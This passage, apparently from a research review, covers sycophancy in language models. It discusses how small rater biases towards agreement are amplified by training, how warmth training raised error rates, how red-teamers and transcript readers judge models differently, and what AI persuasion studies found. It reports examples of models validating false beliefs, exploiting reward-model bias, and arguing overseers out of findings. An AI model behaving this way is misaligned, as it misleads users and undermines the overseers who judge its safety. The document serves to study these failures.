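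People may also mistake an agreeable model for an impartial one. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Participants saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. Validation explained how much they enjoyed the conversation, while a one-sided choice of facts explained the change in their attitudes.

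Asking raters whether an answer is biased could therefore make things worse on political topics, since they might mark down the answer that challenges them. Similarly, when Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts, participants whose model supported them called it "objective" and "fair", and mentioned objectivity about as often as those whose model had criticised them. People in the choice study had tried all three systems, which may have made the flattery easier to spot, but the ones who praised the challenging system's objectivity were also the minority who preferred to be challenged.

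### An accurate assistant that people liked less

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used written instructions to give GPT-5.4-mini different personas. The *objective* persona was told to put accuracy first, stay respectful, disagree where appropriate and hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. The *soft-sycophantic* persona was told to look for merit in the user's view and raise any concerns very gently. The *hard-sycophantic* persona was told to put agreement ahead of accuracy. The *baseline* had no persona instructions.

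Before involving people, the researchers ran all four personas through standard tests. One was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. After the model answered each question, a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to accept a different answer. The table also includes results from the writing study described below.

| Persona | Accepted the user's framing | Accuracy on general knowledge | Accuracy on TruthfulQA after pressure | Improvement in users' writing (0–5 scale) |
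|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20.3% | 53.0% | 81.9% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 50.5% | 54.3% | 59.6% | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 58.8% | 53.6% | 44.7% | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 71.6% | 53.6% | 8.7% | 0.24 |

The instructions changed how the model responded to pushback without making it more ignorant, since the personas were about equally accurate on general-knowledge questions asked without pressure. Even the baseline, which had no instruction to flatter, ended up wrong on about four in ten TruthfulQA questions.

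In the first of two studies with people, 200 participants each discussed three policy proposals (stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one persona. They then rated the persona on five-point scales. The objective persona scored 0.78 points lower than the baseline on respect, 0.64 lower on satisfaction and 0.52 lower on trust. It also scored below both sycophantic personas on respect and satisfaction.

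Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline. The baseline was itself fairly sycophantic, so people may already have had all the flattery they wanted. It also averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, which left little room for a higher score.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but collected ratings on debates with no correct answer, so their study can't show that people punish accuracy. They also acknowledge that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as how much it agreed. People may have rated the objective persona lower because it was blunt, because it disagreed, or both.

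People's opinions changed in about 37% of the discussions, with no clear difference between personas. But participants became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. The overall test for differences between personas on this measure was borderline after correction for multiple tests. Making someone less sure of a poorly supported opinion can be useful, but they might not appreciate it.

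In the second study, 198 other people each wrote two emails, one complaining that a shop had sent cheaper headphones than they had ordered and the other about noisy upstairs neighbours. Each person revised both emails after getting feedback from one persona. An AI grader scored the drafts with no information about which persona had helped. Scores rose by about 0.3 points on average, and the final emails were about equally good in all four groups.

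People who worked with the objective persona added about 15 words per email, compared with about 7 for the soft-sycophantic one. Candid feedback led to more revision but had no measurable benefit. The task may have been too easy for better feedback to matter much.

A company that trained its model on ratings like these would have a reason to move it from the objective persona towards the baseline, but no clear reason to move it further.

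### What the preference data contain

The participants in these experiments were stand-ins for raters. Preference datasets are more direct evidence because they record the kind of choices developers use in training.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did the best-known early analysis. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from data that Anthropic had collected on helpfulness, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to raters' choices:

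P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that raters seem to give the feature. Preference models use the same kind of formula, except that here the score is a sum of named traits.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

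In a second test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and had crowdworkers choose between an answer that corrected the user, with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Because the persuasive answers agreed with someone else, the crowdworkers' mistakes show that persuasive writing can fool a rater who has no personal reason to like the answer.

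The preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, made similar mistakes. It rated the agreeable answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction higher if it came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still won 45% of the time.

These results helped popularise the view that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, argue that this is too simple, because an answer that agrees with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. The researchers, most of them at Meta, had an AI grader assess how agreeable the answers in three datasets were and whether the user's claims deserved agreement. The last column below is calculated from their figures and excludes pairs whose answers were equally agreeable.

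| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable answer won, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public voting site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. In HH-RLHF, for example, preferred answers were 14.5 points more agreeable when the user made a correct factual claim, but only 3.4 points more agreeable when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim.

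Chatbot Arena is a worrying exception. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, its voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, so the AI may be agreeing with something they believe. Community Alignment was designed to study diverse values, which may have encouraged its raters to judge with more detachment. But the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that answered them, so the rater's role is only one possible explanation.

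This analysis measures agreement, not how raters felt about the model. Still, it makes a large, universal preference for flattery look unlikely. The preference is fairly small and varies with the rater and what they have to judge.

### How training exploits a small bias

A small preference can still matter a lot once a company trains a model on it. The formula that turns two scores into a predicted choice, introduced earlier, is called the *Bradley-Terry model*. Suppose, in an invented example, that raters unknowingly give any warm answer a bonus of 0.3. When a warm answer and a plain one are equally good, the chance that a rater picks the warm one is

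1/(1 + e^−0.3) ≈ 57%.

Now suppose the question is about a medicine, and the warm answer is worse by 0.2 because it leaves out a minor side effect. The bonus still puts it ahead by 0.1, so it wins

1/(1 + e^−0.1) ≈ 52% of the time.

A bonus of 0.3 is plausible. In the table above, a win rate of 59% corresponds to a gap of about 0.36, and 52% to about 0.10. But those figures are for agreement with users, some of which was warranted, so they are not estimates of a bias towards warmth.

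A manager who checked 100 comparisons like the one about the medicine would probably not notice the bias, since the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin shrinks to about one point, and a preference model can learn the bias quite precisely. Hiring more raters doesn't help if they share the same taste, because their random mistakes cancel out but the bias remains.

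Training then turns the raters' slight preference into a consistent one. Raters pick the worse answer only 52% of the time, but that answer gets the higher score, so a system that writes both answers and keeps the higher-scoring one will keep the worse one every time.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the standard version, training maximises the average score minus β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the model's probabilities have changed. The model that maximises this quantity gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If the original model wrote the two answers equally often, the odds of the warm, worse answer become e^(0.1/β).

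| Strength of the penalty (β) | Odds of the warm, worse answer | How often the trained model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.02 | 148 to 1 | 99% |

When β is 1, the model copies the raters' split. Developers usually set β much lower because they want the model to give the best answers rather than reproduce raters' doubts. That makes sense when the scores are right, but it also magnifies any errors in them.

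The problem is worse because friendliness is easier to produce than accuracy. A model can be accurate only when it can produce the right answer, but it can add "What a thoughtful question!" to any response. If both raise the score, training will increase friendliness first. A preference model trained mostly on examples of mild friendliness might even give higher scores to gushing that no rater would enjoy. If so, training could push a model's friendliness past the point where Naveed and Fain found no further gain in approval.

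Optimising a model for raters' preferences has mixed effects on sycophancy in practice. Sharma and colleagues had a model write up to 32 answers to each question and kept the one that Claude 2's preference model scored highest. As the number of answers increased, the model became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's actual training, it became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to give kinder feedback on work that users said they liked. Some sycophancy was present before this stage of training, so raters' choices can't be the only cause.

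They also tried to use the preference model to remove sycophancy. They told a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 answers to each misconception and kept the one with the highest score. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the winning answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% if an ideal judge had always chosen a truthful answer when there was one. In many cases, the model had written a truthful answer but the preference model scored a sycophantic one higher.

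Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed a bias growing during training, although their raters were AI graders. They had a model write scoring guides for pleasant-sounding values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the guides rewarded it anyway. The one for social harmony, for instance, favoured answers that avoid "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with guides that emphasised either a value or its opposite.

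After 10 training steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The gap rose to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. For supportiveness alone, it reached 5.98 points. The researchers picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to produce the effect. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. So the experiment shows that training can amplify a grader's bias, but not how often this happens in real products.

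Real products have had this problem, though, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was too sycophantic.

### Errors that come with warmth

Rewarding warmth could lead to more errors even if raters never preferred a wrong answer to a right one. The warmth-training study mentioned earlier, which found that error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points, has since appeared in *Nature* as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

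The researchers began with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, with 3,667 replies in total. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound warmer without changing its meaning, and checked a random sample of 50 rewrites. They then trained five models, all now old, to imitate the warmer replies: two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. To check that the training had worked, they used another language model to measure whether each reply was more likely to follow a phrase like "My friend said" or one like "The stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

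The original and warm versions then answered the same questions.

| Test | What it covers | Increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 points |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so these are large increases, averaging about 60% in relative terms.

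The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11 points when users also stated a wrong belief, and to 12.1 points when they expressed an emotion as well. Sadness had the largest effect of any emotion. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) gives the example of a user who thinks Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that Hitler killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and claimed that declassified documents supported the escape.

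The *Nature* abstract says error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average increase on each of the four tests was below 10. The press release says "10 to 30 per cent more mistakes", which is also hard to reconcile with an average relative increase of 60%. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, gives slightly different figures, with a rise of 5.2 points rather than 5.4 on conspiracy theories and an average relative increase of 59.7% rather than 60.3%. It also says that sadness nearly doubled the gap, because it compares 11.9 points for sad users with a baseline of 6.8. The published version uses a baseline of 7.43 points and reports an increase of 60%.

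Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers needed a control. They had the replies in the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional) and trained three of the models on the new versions. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. In the preprint, the researchers had tried this with only two models and reported significant differences in about 90% of conditions.

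The control makes it unlikely that retraining in general caused the errors. Shorter answers don't explain them either, because the increase in errors was still 6.99 points after the researchers adjusted for the warm models writing less. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

However, the study doesn't fully separate warmth from agreement. The warm style included validating language along with empathy and informality, so the training may have taught the models to validate people as well as to sound kind. No raters chose between answers in this training, so the results show what can happen to a model when a developer trains it for warmth, not whether overseers judge a warm model more leniently. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why warmth might lead to errors, but they tested neither. Models may learn from human writing that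 kind people avoid hard truths, or earlier rounds of human feedback may have rewarded warmth over correctness.

The errors would have been easy to miss. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused about as many harmful requests as the originals on AdvBench, a standard set of prompts for testing safeguards. A company that ran only these tests could reasonably have concluded that it had changed only the model's tone.

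One likely reason is that these tests give a model little opportunity to please anyone, since a multiple-choice question involves no user with feelings or a mistaken belief. This can't be the whole explanation, because the warm models also made more errors on plain trivia questions. The researchers say they don't know exactly which features of a task bring the errors out. The gap was widest when users were both upset and wrong, so red-teamers have good reason to test warm models with such users.

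## People who talked to the model compared with people who read the transcript

A company that tests how its model responds to upset, mistaken users has to decide who should judge the conversations. It could ask the testers who had them, or give the transcripts to people who have never talked to the model. Only the testers had a chance to build rapport with the model, so if they give the same replies higher scores than the readers do, rapport may be the reason.

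The two groups' ratings could also differ for reasons other than rapport. Suppose a tester spends forty minutes getting a warm model to write a message that would coax a bank password out of a pensioner, and tells the model that the message is for a crime novel. The tester knows this is a cover story, but a reader might believe it and see the message as harmless fiction. After forty minutes of work, the tester would also like to have a result. And if the company pays a bonus for each successful attack, the tester has a reason to call a vague reply a success.

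All of this pushes attackers towards reporting more harm, so it can hide leniency. If rapport lowers an attacker's harm score by 0.5 points and eagerness for a result raises it by 0.8, the attacker scores 0.3 points above the readers and looks strict. An attacker's harm score is therefore better evidence about rapport when it is lower than the readers' scores than when it is higher.

None of the studies below varied how warm the model was, so at best they show how taking part in a conversation affects a judgement.

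### Chatbots that calm and comfort people

Cho, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?*, studied chatbots that try to calm online arguments. They took 20 heated threads from Reddit and had crowdworkers play the commenter who had caused the trouble. A chatbot moderator stepped in, and the two sent three messages each. The crowdworker then rated, from 0 to 4, how much more cooperative and respectful the moderator had made them, and how fair and specific it had been. Four other crowdworkers read each conversation and answered the same questions.

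The readers gave the moderators built on GPT-4 significantly lower marks than the participants did for making users cooperative and respectful. The two groups gave about the same marks for fairness and specificity.

We would expect this if rapport affected the vaguer judgements but not the more factual ones. But Cho and colleagues' explanation, that the participants felt an influence that didn't show in what they wrote, is at least as plausible. Whether a moderator made someone more cooperative depends partly on that person's state of mind, which a reader can only guess at.

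The study's ratings of the weaker chatbots also fit poorly with the rapport theory. Readers gave the two moderators built on Cosmo-XL, an older dialogue model, higher marks than participants did. If talking to a chatbot made people lenient in general, participants should have rated these two higher than readers did. Perhaps people warm to a good conversational partner and get annoyed with a bad one. Or perhaps the readers, who had less at stake, stayed closer to the middle of the scale.

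The researchers also asked how much people liked the commenter. Those who liked the commenter more tended to say the moderator had done more to make that person cooperative and respectful, and this was equally true of readers and participants (correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.43). Liking had almost no relationship with ratings for fairness and specificity. These results don't prove bias, because a likeable commenter may really have been easier for the moderator to influence. The question also measured liking for a person rather than for the chatbot. But readers can evidently come to like someone in a transcript, so they aren't a perfectly neutral standard.

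*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) used 1,920 conversations with four chatbots designed to be empathetic. Crowdworkers had acted out emotional situations with the chatbots and then rated the chatbots for qualities such as politeness, empathy and likability. The researchers had three new people read each conversation and rate the chatbot in the same way. For individual conversations, the readers' scores correlated with the crowdworkers' at only 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

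However, the readers also barely agreed with one another. Their agreement, measured by *Krippendorff's alpha*, ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A rough calculation from the 0.11 suggests that, with this much noise, the average of three such readers' ratings could reach a correlation of only about 0.5 with any other measure.

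GPT-4's scores from the same transcripts correlated more strongly with the participants' scores than the human readers' did, reaching 0.58 with detailed instructions. GPT-4 hadn't taken part in the conversations either, so the human readers' absence from them can't fully explain their poor results. A low correlation also doesn't show which group was more generous, because readers' scores could correlate perfectly with participants' scores while being a point lower for every conversation.

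Svikhnushina and Pu conclude that participants' ratings are the better standard and that developers should prioritize them. That makes sense for ratings of satisfaction. If a grieving person found a chatbot comforting, a reader who finds the same replies trite isn't correcting a mistake.

Rapport is part of what a satisfaction survey is meant to measure, but in a safety rating it is a source of error. If a chatbot tells someone to stop taking their heart medicine, the advice is just as dangerous when the person found it comforting, and the comfort is a reason to put less trust in their judgment of its safety. Participants do know some things that matter for safety, such as whether they felt pressured or what they meant by an ambiguous request. A company can ask them about those things without letting them decide how harmful the reply was.

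The gap between participants and outsiders may disappear when there is little to feel rapport with. *Ouvia* (2026) had people rate the usability of a speech translation system, either from recordings of their own interactions or from interactions they had taken no part in. After adjusting for translation quality and other factors, the researchers estimated almost no difference between the two groups (0.009 points, p = .87). But this may also be because it is easier to agree on whether a translation is usable than on whether a chatbot is empathetic.

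### Attackers and the people who check their work

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks from 324 Anthropic crowdworkers who were asked to make an AI behave badly. After each attack, the attacker rated its success from 0 to 4. Three reviewers then rated each of 1,000 of these transcripts on the same scale. Half of the 1,000 came from a model that had only been prompted to behave well, and half from one trained with human feedback.

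The researchers turned the ratings into a yes-or-no verdict, with 3 or 4 counting as a success, and measured agreement with *Fleiss's kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.49 for the attacker and the three reviewers together, and 0.55 for the reviewers alone. Three of the six possible pairs among the four raters include the attacker, so these figures imply that kappa between the attacker and a reviewer was typically about 0.43.

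Attackers therefore judged the replies slightly differently from reviewers, but kappa doesn't measure which group was more lenient. Attackers may have excused replies that the reviewers condemned, or claimed successes that the reviewers rejected. The second is quite possible because their job was to get the model to misbehave, although their pay didn't depend on success. Most earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, which mainly rewarded speed, and some reused one template for many attacks.

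Rapport isn't needed to explain the difference, either. Ganguli and colleagues hired the reviewers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and gave them a shared Slack channel to ask questions and compare examples. Nearly all the attackers came from another site, Mechanical Turk. Reviewers who talk to each other will probably agree more, whatever the attackers felt about the model. Some disagreement is inevitable when nobody has defined success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) found that the choice of evaluator and cutoff can change which model looks more robust.

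Lenient attackers would be a problem in training as well as in testing. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how developers trained a chatbot called Sparrow to follow rules, such as not offering financial advice. Each participant tried to make Sparrow break a rule and then said whether it had. The developers used these answers to train Sparrow, much as they did with raters' preferences. If participants had excused charming evasions, Sparrow could have learned that these were acceptable.

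*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a later project at Google DeepMind, removed several of the confounds. In it, 225 people attacked a model in 8,360 conversations and said afterwards whether it had broken the rule. Two annotators then judged each transcript. The attackers and annotators came largely from the same pool, and the published totals imply that at least 198 of the attackers also worked as annotators, though never on a conversation they had already seen. The company paid everyone for their time, so nobody gained by claiming a success or by rushing. Comparing the two sets of verdicts would nearly isolate the effect of having had the conversation, at least on topics where the annotators weren't medical or fact-checking specialists.

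But readers can take the model's side too. In *STAR*, when the model followed the rule at first and produced harmful content later, some annotators argued that the attacker was to blame for forcing or tricking it. Readers may be more likely to side with the model after seeing someone lie to it for sixteen messages.

### Which side is more lenient

Other red-teaming data do give a direction, but they don't all give the same one.

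In two contests, attackers claimed more harm than the judges confirmed. At a public event in Las Vegas in 2023, attackers submitted 6,384 claimed successes, and the organisers accepted 2,702 of them, according to *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) describes an online contest in which people tried to get harmful pictures from image generators using innocent-looking prompts. Five trained raters checked each of the 1,518 submissions.

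| Type of harm | Images the attackers gave this label | Images at least one rater gave it | Images at least three raters gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |

Attackers and raters mostly agreed about nudity, but almost never about stereotypes. The researchers suggest that people's backgrounds strongly influence what they see as a stereotype. An attacker also knows what a prompt was meant to produce, and so may see it in the image. Rapport is an unlikely explanation, because the attackers typed prompts into a form and didn't know which generator had made which image. The contest shows that attackers and raters can disagree widely even when nobody has had a conversation with a model.

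Neither contest could have revealed much leniency among the attackers, because the judges saw only the replies the attackers chose to submit. A bad reply that an attacker thought was fine never reached a judge.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, avoided this problem in a pilot by having expert annotators read conversations whether or not the attacker had claimed a success. The pilot tested AI applications that planned trips, planned meals or discussed television shows without spoilers. Red-teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, while ordinary testers just used them. Both groups filled in questionnaires, and the annotators assessed the conversations. NIST converted the answers into scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk, and published three examples.

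| Application | Red-teamers | Annotators reading red-team conversations | Ordinary testers | Annotators reading ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 2.24 | 3.52 | 1.67 | 3.06 |
| Television guide | 3.34 | 3.75 | 5.00 | 3.58 |
| Meal planner | 3.05 | 3.74 | 2.03 | 3.56 |

The red-teamers reported less risk than the annotators in all three cases, and the ordinary testers did so in two. This is what we would expect if rapport made testers more lenient. The red-teamers even had some reason to report more risk, because they came from a contest with 457 entrants and the organisers picked the team for a later event from the 30 highest scorers (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). However, their questionnaire answers may not have counted towards their contest scores.

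Unfortunately, the red-teamers and the annotators answered different questions. The red-teamers' score combined how many of their attacks had succeeded with how relevant they found the application's information. The annotators answered more questions, including whether the application had broken its rules. On that question, their scores for the three applications were 3.87, 5.40 and 4.24. The red-teamers' scores for successful attacks on the same applications were 1.98, 3.13 and 1.89.

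A gap that large could arise without any leniency. An attacker who fails nine times and succeeds once will truthfully report a low success rate, and an annotator will truthfully report that the application broke its rules. The pilot had three examples and asked the two groups different questions, so it is only weak evidence that people who talk to an application go easier on it. It would have been much more informative if the red-teamers had also answered the annotators' questions.

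### Catching a liar

Overseers sometimes have to decide whether a model is deceiving them, which can be harder than spotting an offensive reply. Psychologists have asked whether it is easier to catch a human liar by talking to them or by watching them.

Buller, Strzyzewski and Hunsaker (1991) found that people who talked with a possible liar were worse at detecting deception than people who observed the conversation. McCornack and Parks (1986) had already proposed that as two people grow closer, they become more confident that they can tell when the other is lying, which leads them to presume honesty and miss more lies. In signal detection terms, this presumption is a form of leniency. A red-teamer who has spent weeks with a model might similarly come to feel that they know when it is bluffing.

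This is an analogy from human relationships, and a more recent experiment with AI found the opposite, that people who took part in the conversations judged more accurately than people who read the transcripts. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) used conversations in which interrogators had tried to tell whether they were talking to a person or a machine. They gave 500 of the transcripts to 109 students, who each read 50 and made the same judgement. The interrogators had been right 64.8% of the time, and the students were right 48.6% of the time. The most convincing version of GPT-4 passed as human in 51% of the original conversations and 78% of the students' judgements.

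The interrogators had volunteered through social media, while the students were earning course credit, so some of the difference may come from who the participants were and how hard they tried. But the interrogators also had the advantage of choosing each question to test a suspicion and seeing how long the answers took.

Red-teamers are more like these interrogators than like someone chatting with a friend, because their task requires them to be suspicious. If a company gives the scoring to someone who never talked to the model, that person will have no rapport with it, but may miss evasiveness that the tester sensed.

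## Persuasion experiments and what they say about charm

A model can also argue with the person judging it. Suppose a red-teamer marks an answer about pesticides as dangerous, and the model objects that the same facts are printed on the product's label. The red-teamer might drop the finding because they like the model, which would be a bias from rapport, but they might also drop it because the model tailored its argument to them or gave them a lot of reasons, which would not.

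The psychologist Robert Cialdini made the best-known argument for the power of liking. One of his principles of influence is that people are more willing to say yes to someone they know and like. He gives the example of a Tupperware party, where guests buy from a friend hosting the sale. Some researchers expect people to respond to likable machines in the same way. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites work by Lucas and colleagues on how small talk and self-disclosure build rapport that a persuasive agent can use.

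Cialdini's liking principle is about compliance, whereas most experiments on AI persuasion measure what people believe. A guest at a Tupperware party can buy the containers because she likes the host, without thinking any better of the containers.

### Claims, personal details and listening

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK had conversations with one of 19 language models, each on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with the model, which argued for a set position, and then rated their agreement again. Averaged across models and methods, the conversations shifted opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

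Each model received one of eight instructions at random. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points. Those told to supply facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6 points, more than with any other instruction. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the study's conditions.

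Personal information helped much less. Giving the model details such as the person's age, politics and reasons for their view added 0.43 points on average, about as much as one or two extra claims.

None of the instructions told a model to be likeable. The closest was to use *deep canvassing*, a technique from doorstep campaigning in which the canvasser draws out someone's views and listens before arguing. Models given this instruction were significantly less persuasive than models given the plain one. This is some evidence against rapport's power to persuade, but a model that spends its turns listening has fewer left for arguing, and it can listen well without being liked.

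A conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Rapport could be part of the reason, but a conversation also has room for more claims and for answers to objections.

The more persuasive models were often less accurate. Across the study, a fact-checking model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the researchers told it to use facts and evidence, and 78% under the other instructions. The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people, because a model told to make things up produced more of them without becoming more persuasive. An auditor could still face a model that is most convincing when more than a third of its claims are wrong.

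A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The researchers then limited the AI to a debater's message length and writing speed. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received coaching.

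The researchers concluded that the AI's advantage came from the volume of information, which is probably right. But when they slowed the AI down, people also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less. Both ratings fell by between six and seven points, while ratings of the strength of its arguments fell by about 12. So the experiment also changed the AI's charm, though less than its number of claims.

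The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, though the persuaders chose their approach rather than being assigned one.

### Taking out the facts or the rapport

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a conversation with an AI could considerably weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The AI supplied evidence tailored to each person, but it was also patient and polite, so either the evidence or the manner could have been responsible.

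Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment and removed the possible causes one at a time. People described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with GPT-4. Another language model then scored GPT-4's first message on its use of various strategies. "Rapport" included validating the person, finding common ground and attending to their feelings. The table shows the scores for facts and rapport, in standard deviations from the standard version.

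| Instruction to the AI | Facts and evidence | Rapport | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 0 | 0 | 10.9 |
| Inform rather than persuade | −0.17 | −1.42 | 11.6 |
| Keep replies as short as possible | −0.35 | −1.12 | 13.8 |
| Persuade without facts or reasoning | −1.90 | −0.03 | 3.8 |

Two versions of the AI showed much less rapport than the standard version but were about as persuasive. The version without facts showed as much rapport as the standard one but lost about two-thirds of its persuasive effect.

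Warmth fell only as a side effect when the researchers told the AI to inform or to be brief. The comparisons could also reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so they could have missed an effect of rapport of a few points. And the AI without facts filled its messages instead with stories and with sympathy for people such as the victims of 9/11, which may have put some believers off.

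In a second experiment, with the newer GPT-5.2, a single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation, even though one message leaves almost no opportunity to build rapport.

### Knowing the listener

Much of the evidence that personalisation makes AI more persuasive comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), in which people debated either GPT-4 or another person. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had personal information about the participant. Without that information, its advantage was smaller and not statistically significant (p = .31).

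That doesn't prove the personal information made the difference, because the two conditions may not differ significantly from each other. The study varied the information the model had, not its warmth, so it provides little evidence about the effect of liking.

Later results have been mixed. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which personalisation at first looked like the most effective strategy, but a fourth experiment added a group without personalisation and found no significant difference. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, also found conflicting results and suggested that researchers ask which kinds of personalisation work and by how much.

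### A warm assistant that argues with experts

Yazan and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which randomised warmth. They had 407 people in the UK read about Harborview, an invented city that was planning flood barriers. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended setting money aside for them. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. A model trying to talk an auditor out of a finding would do something fairly similar.

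The assistant made the same prewritten arguments to everyone. The warm version added greetings, praise and emojis, and some versions also explained the arguments in terms of the person's job or hobbies.

Warmth on its own made the assistant less persuasive. People's confidence in the experts fell about seven points less with the warm assistant than with the plain, neutral one (p = .031). References to people's backgrounds had a similar effect. An assistant with both features was about as persuasive as the plain one.

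Neither feature detectably changed what people decided. In every group, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. The assistant strongly influenced people's decisions, but its charm contributed little to that influence.

The effect on confidence was no longer significant once Yazan and colleagues adjusted for the length and readability of the answers. It was also in the opposite direction to the result of their quiz with planted errors, which was just as fragile. Both results could still be real. The quiz chatbot only answered questions, while this assistant was contradicting experts. Praise from someone trying to persuade is more likely to arouse the suspicion of flattery that Sun and Wang observed.

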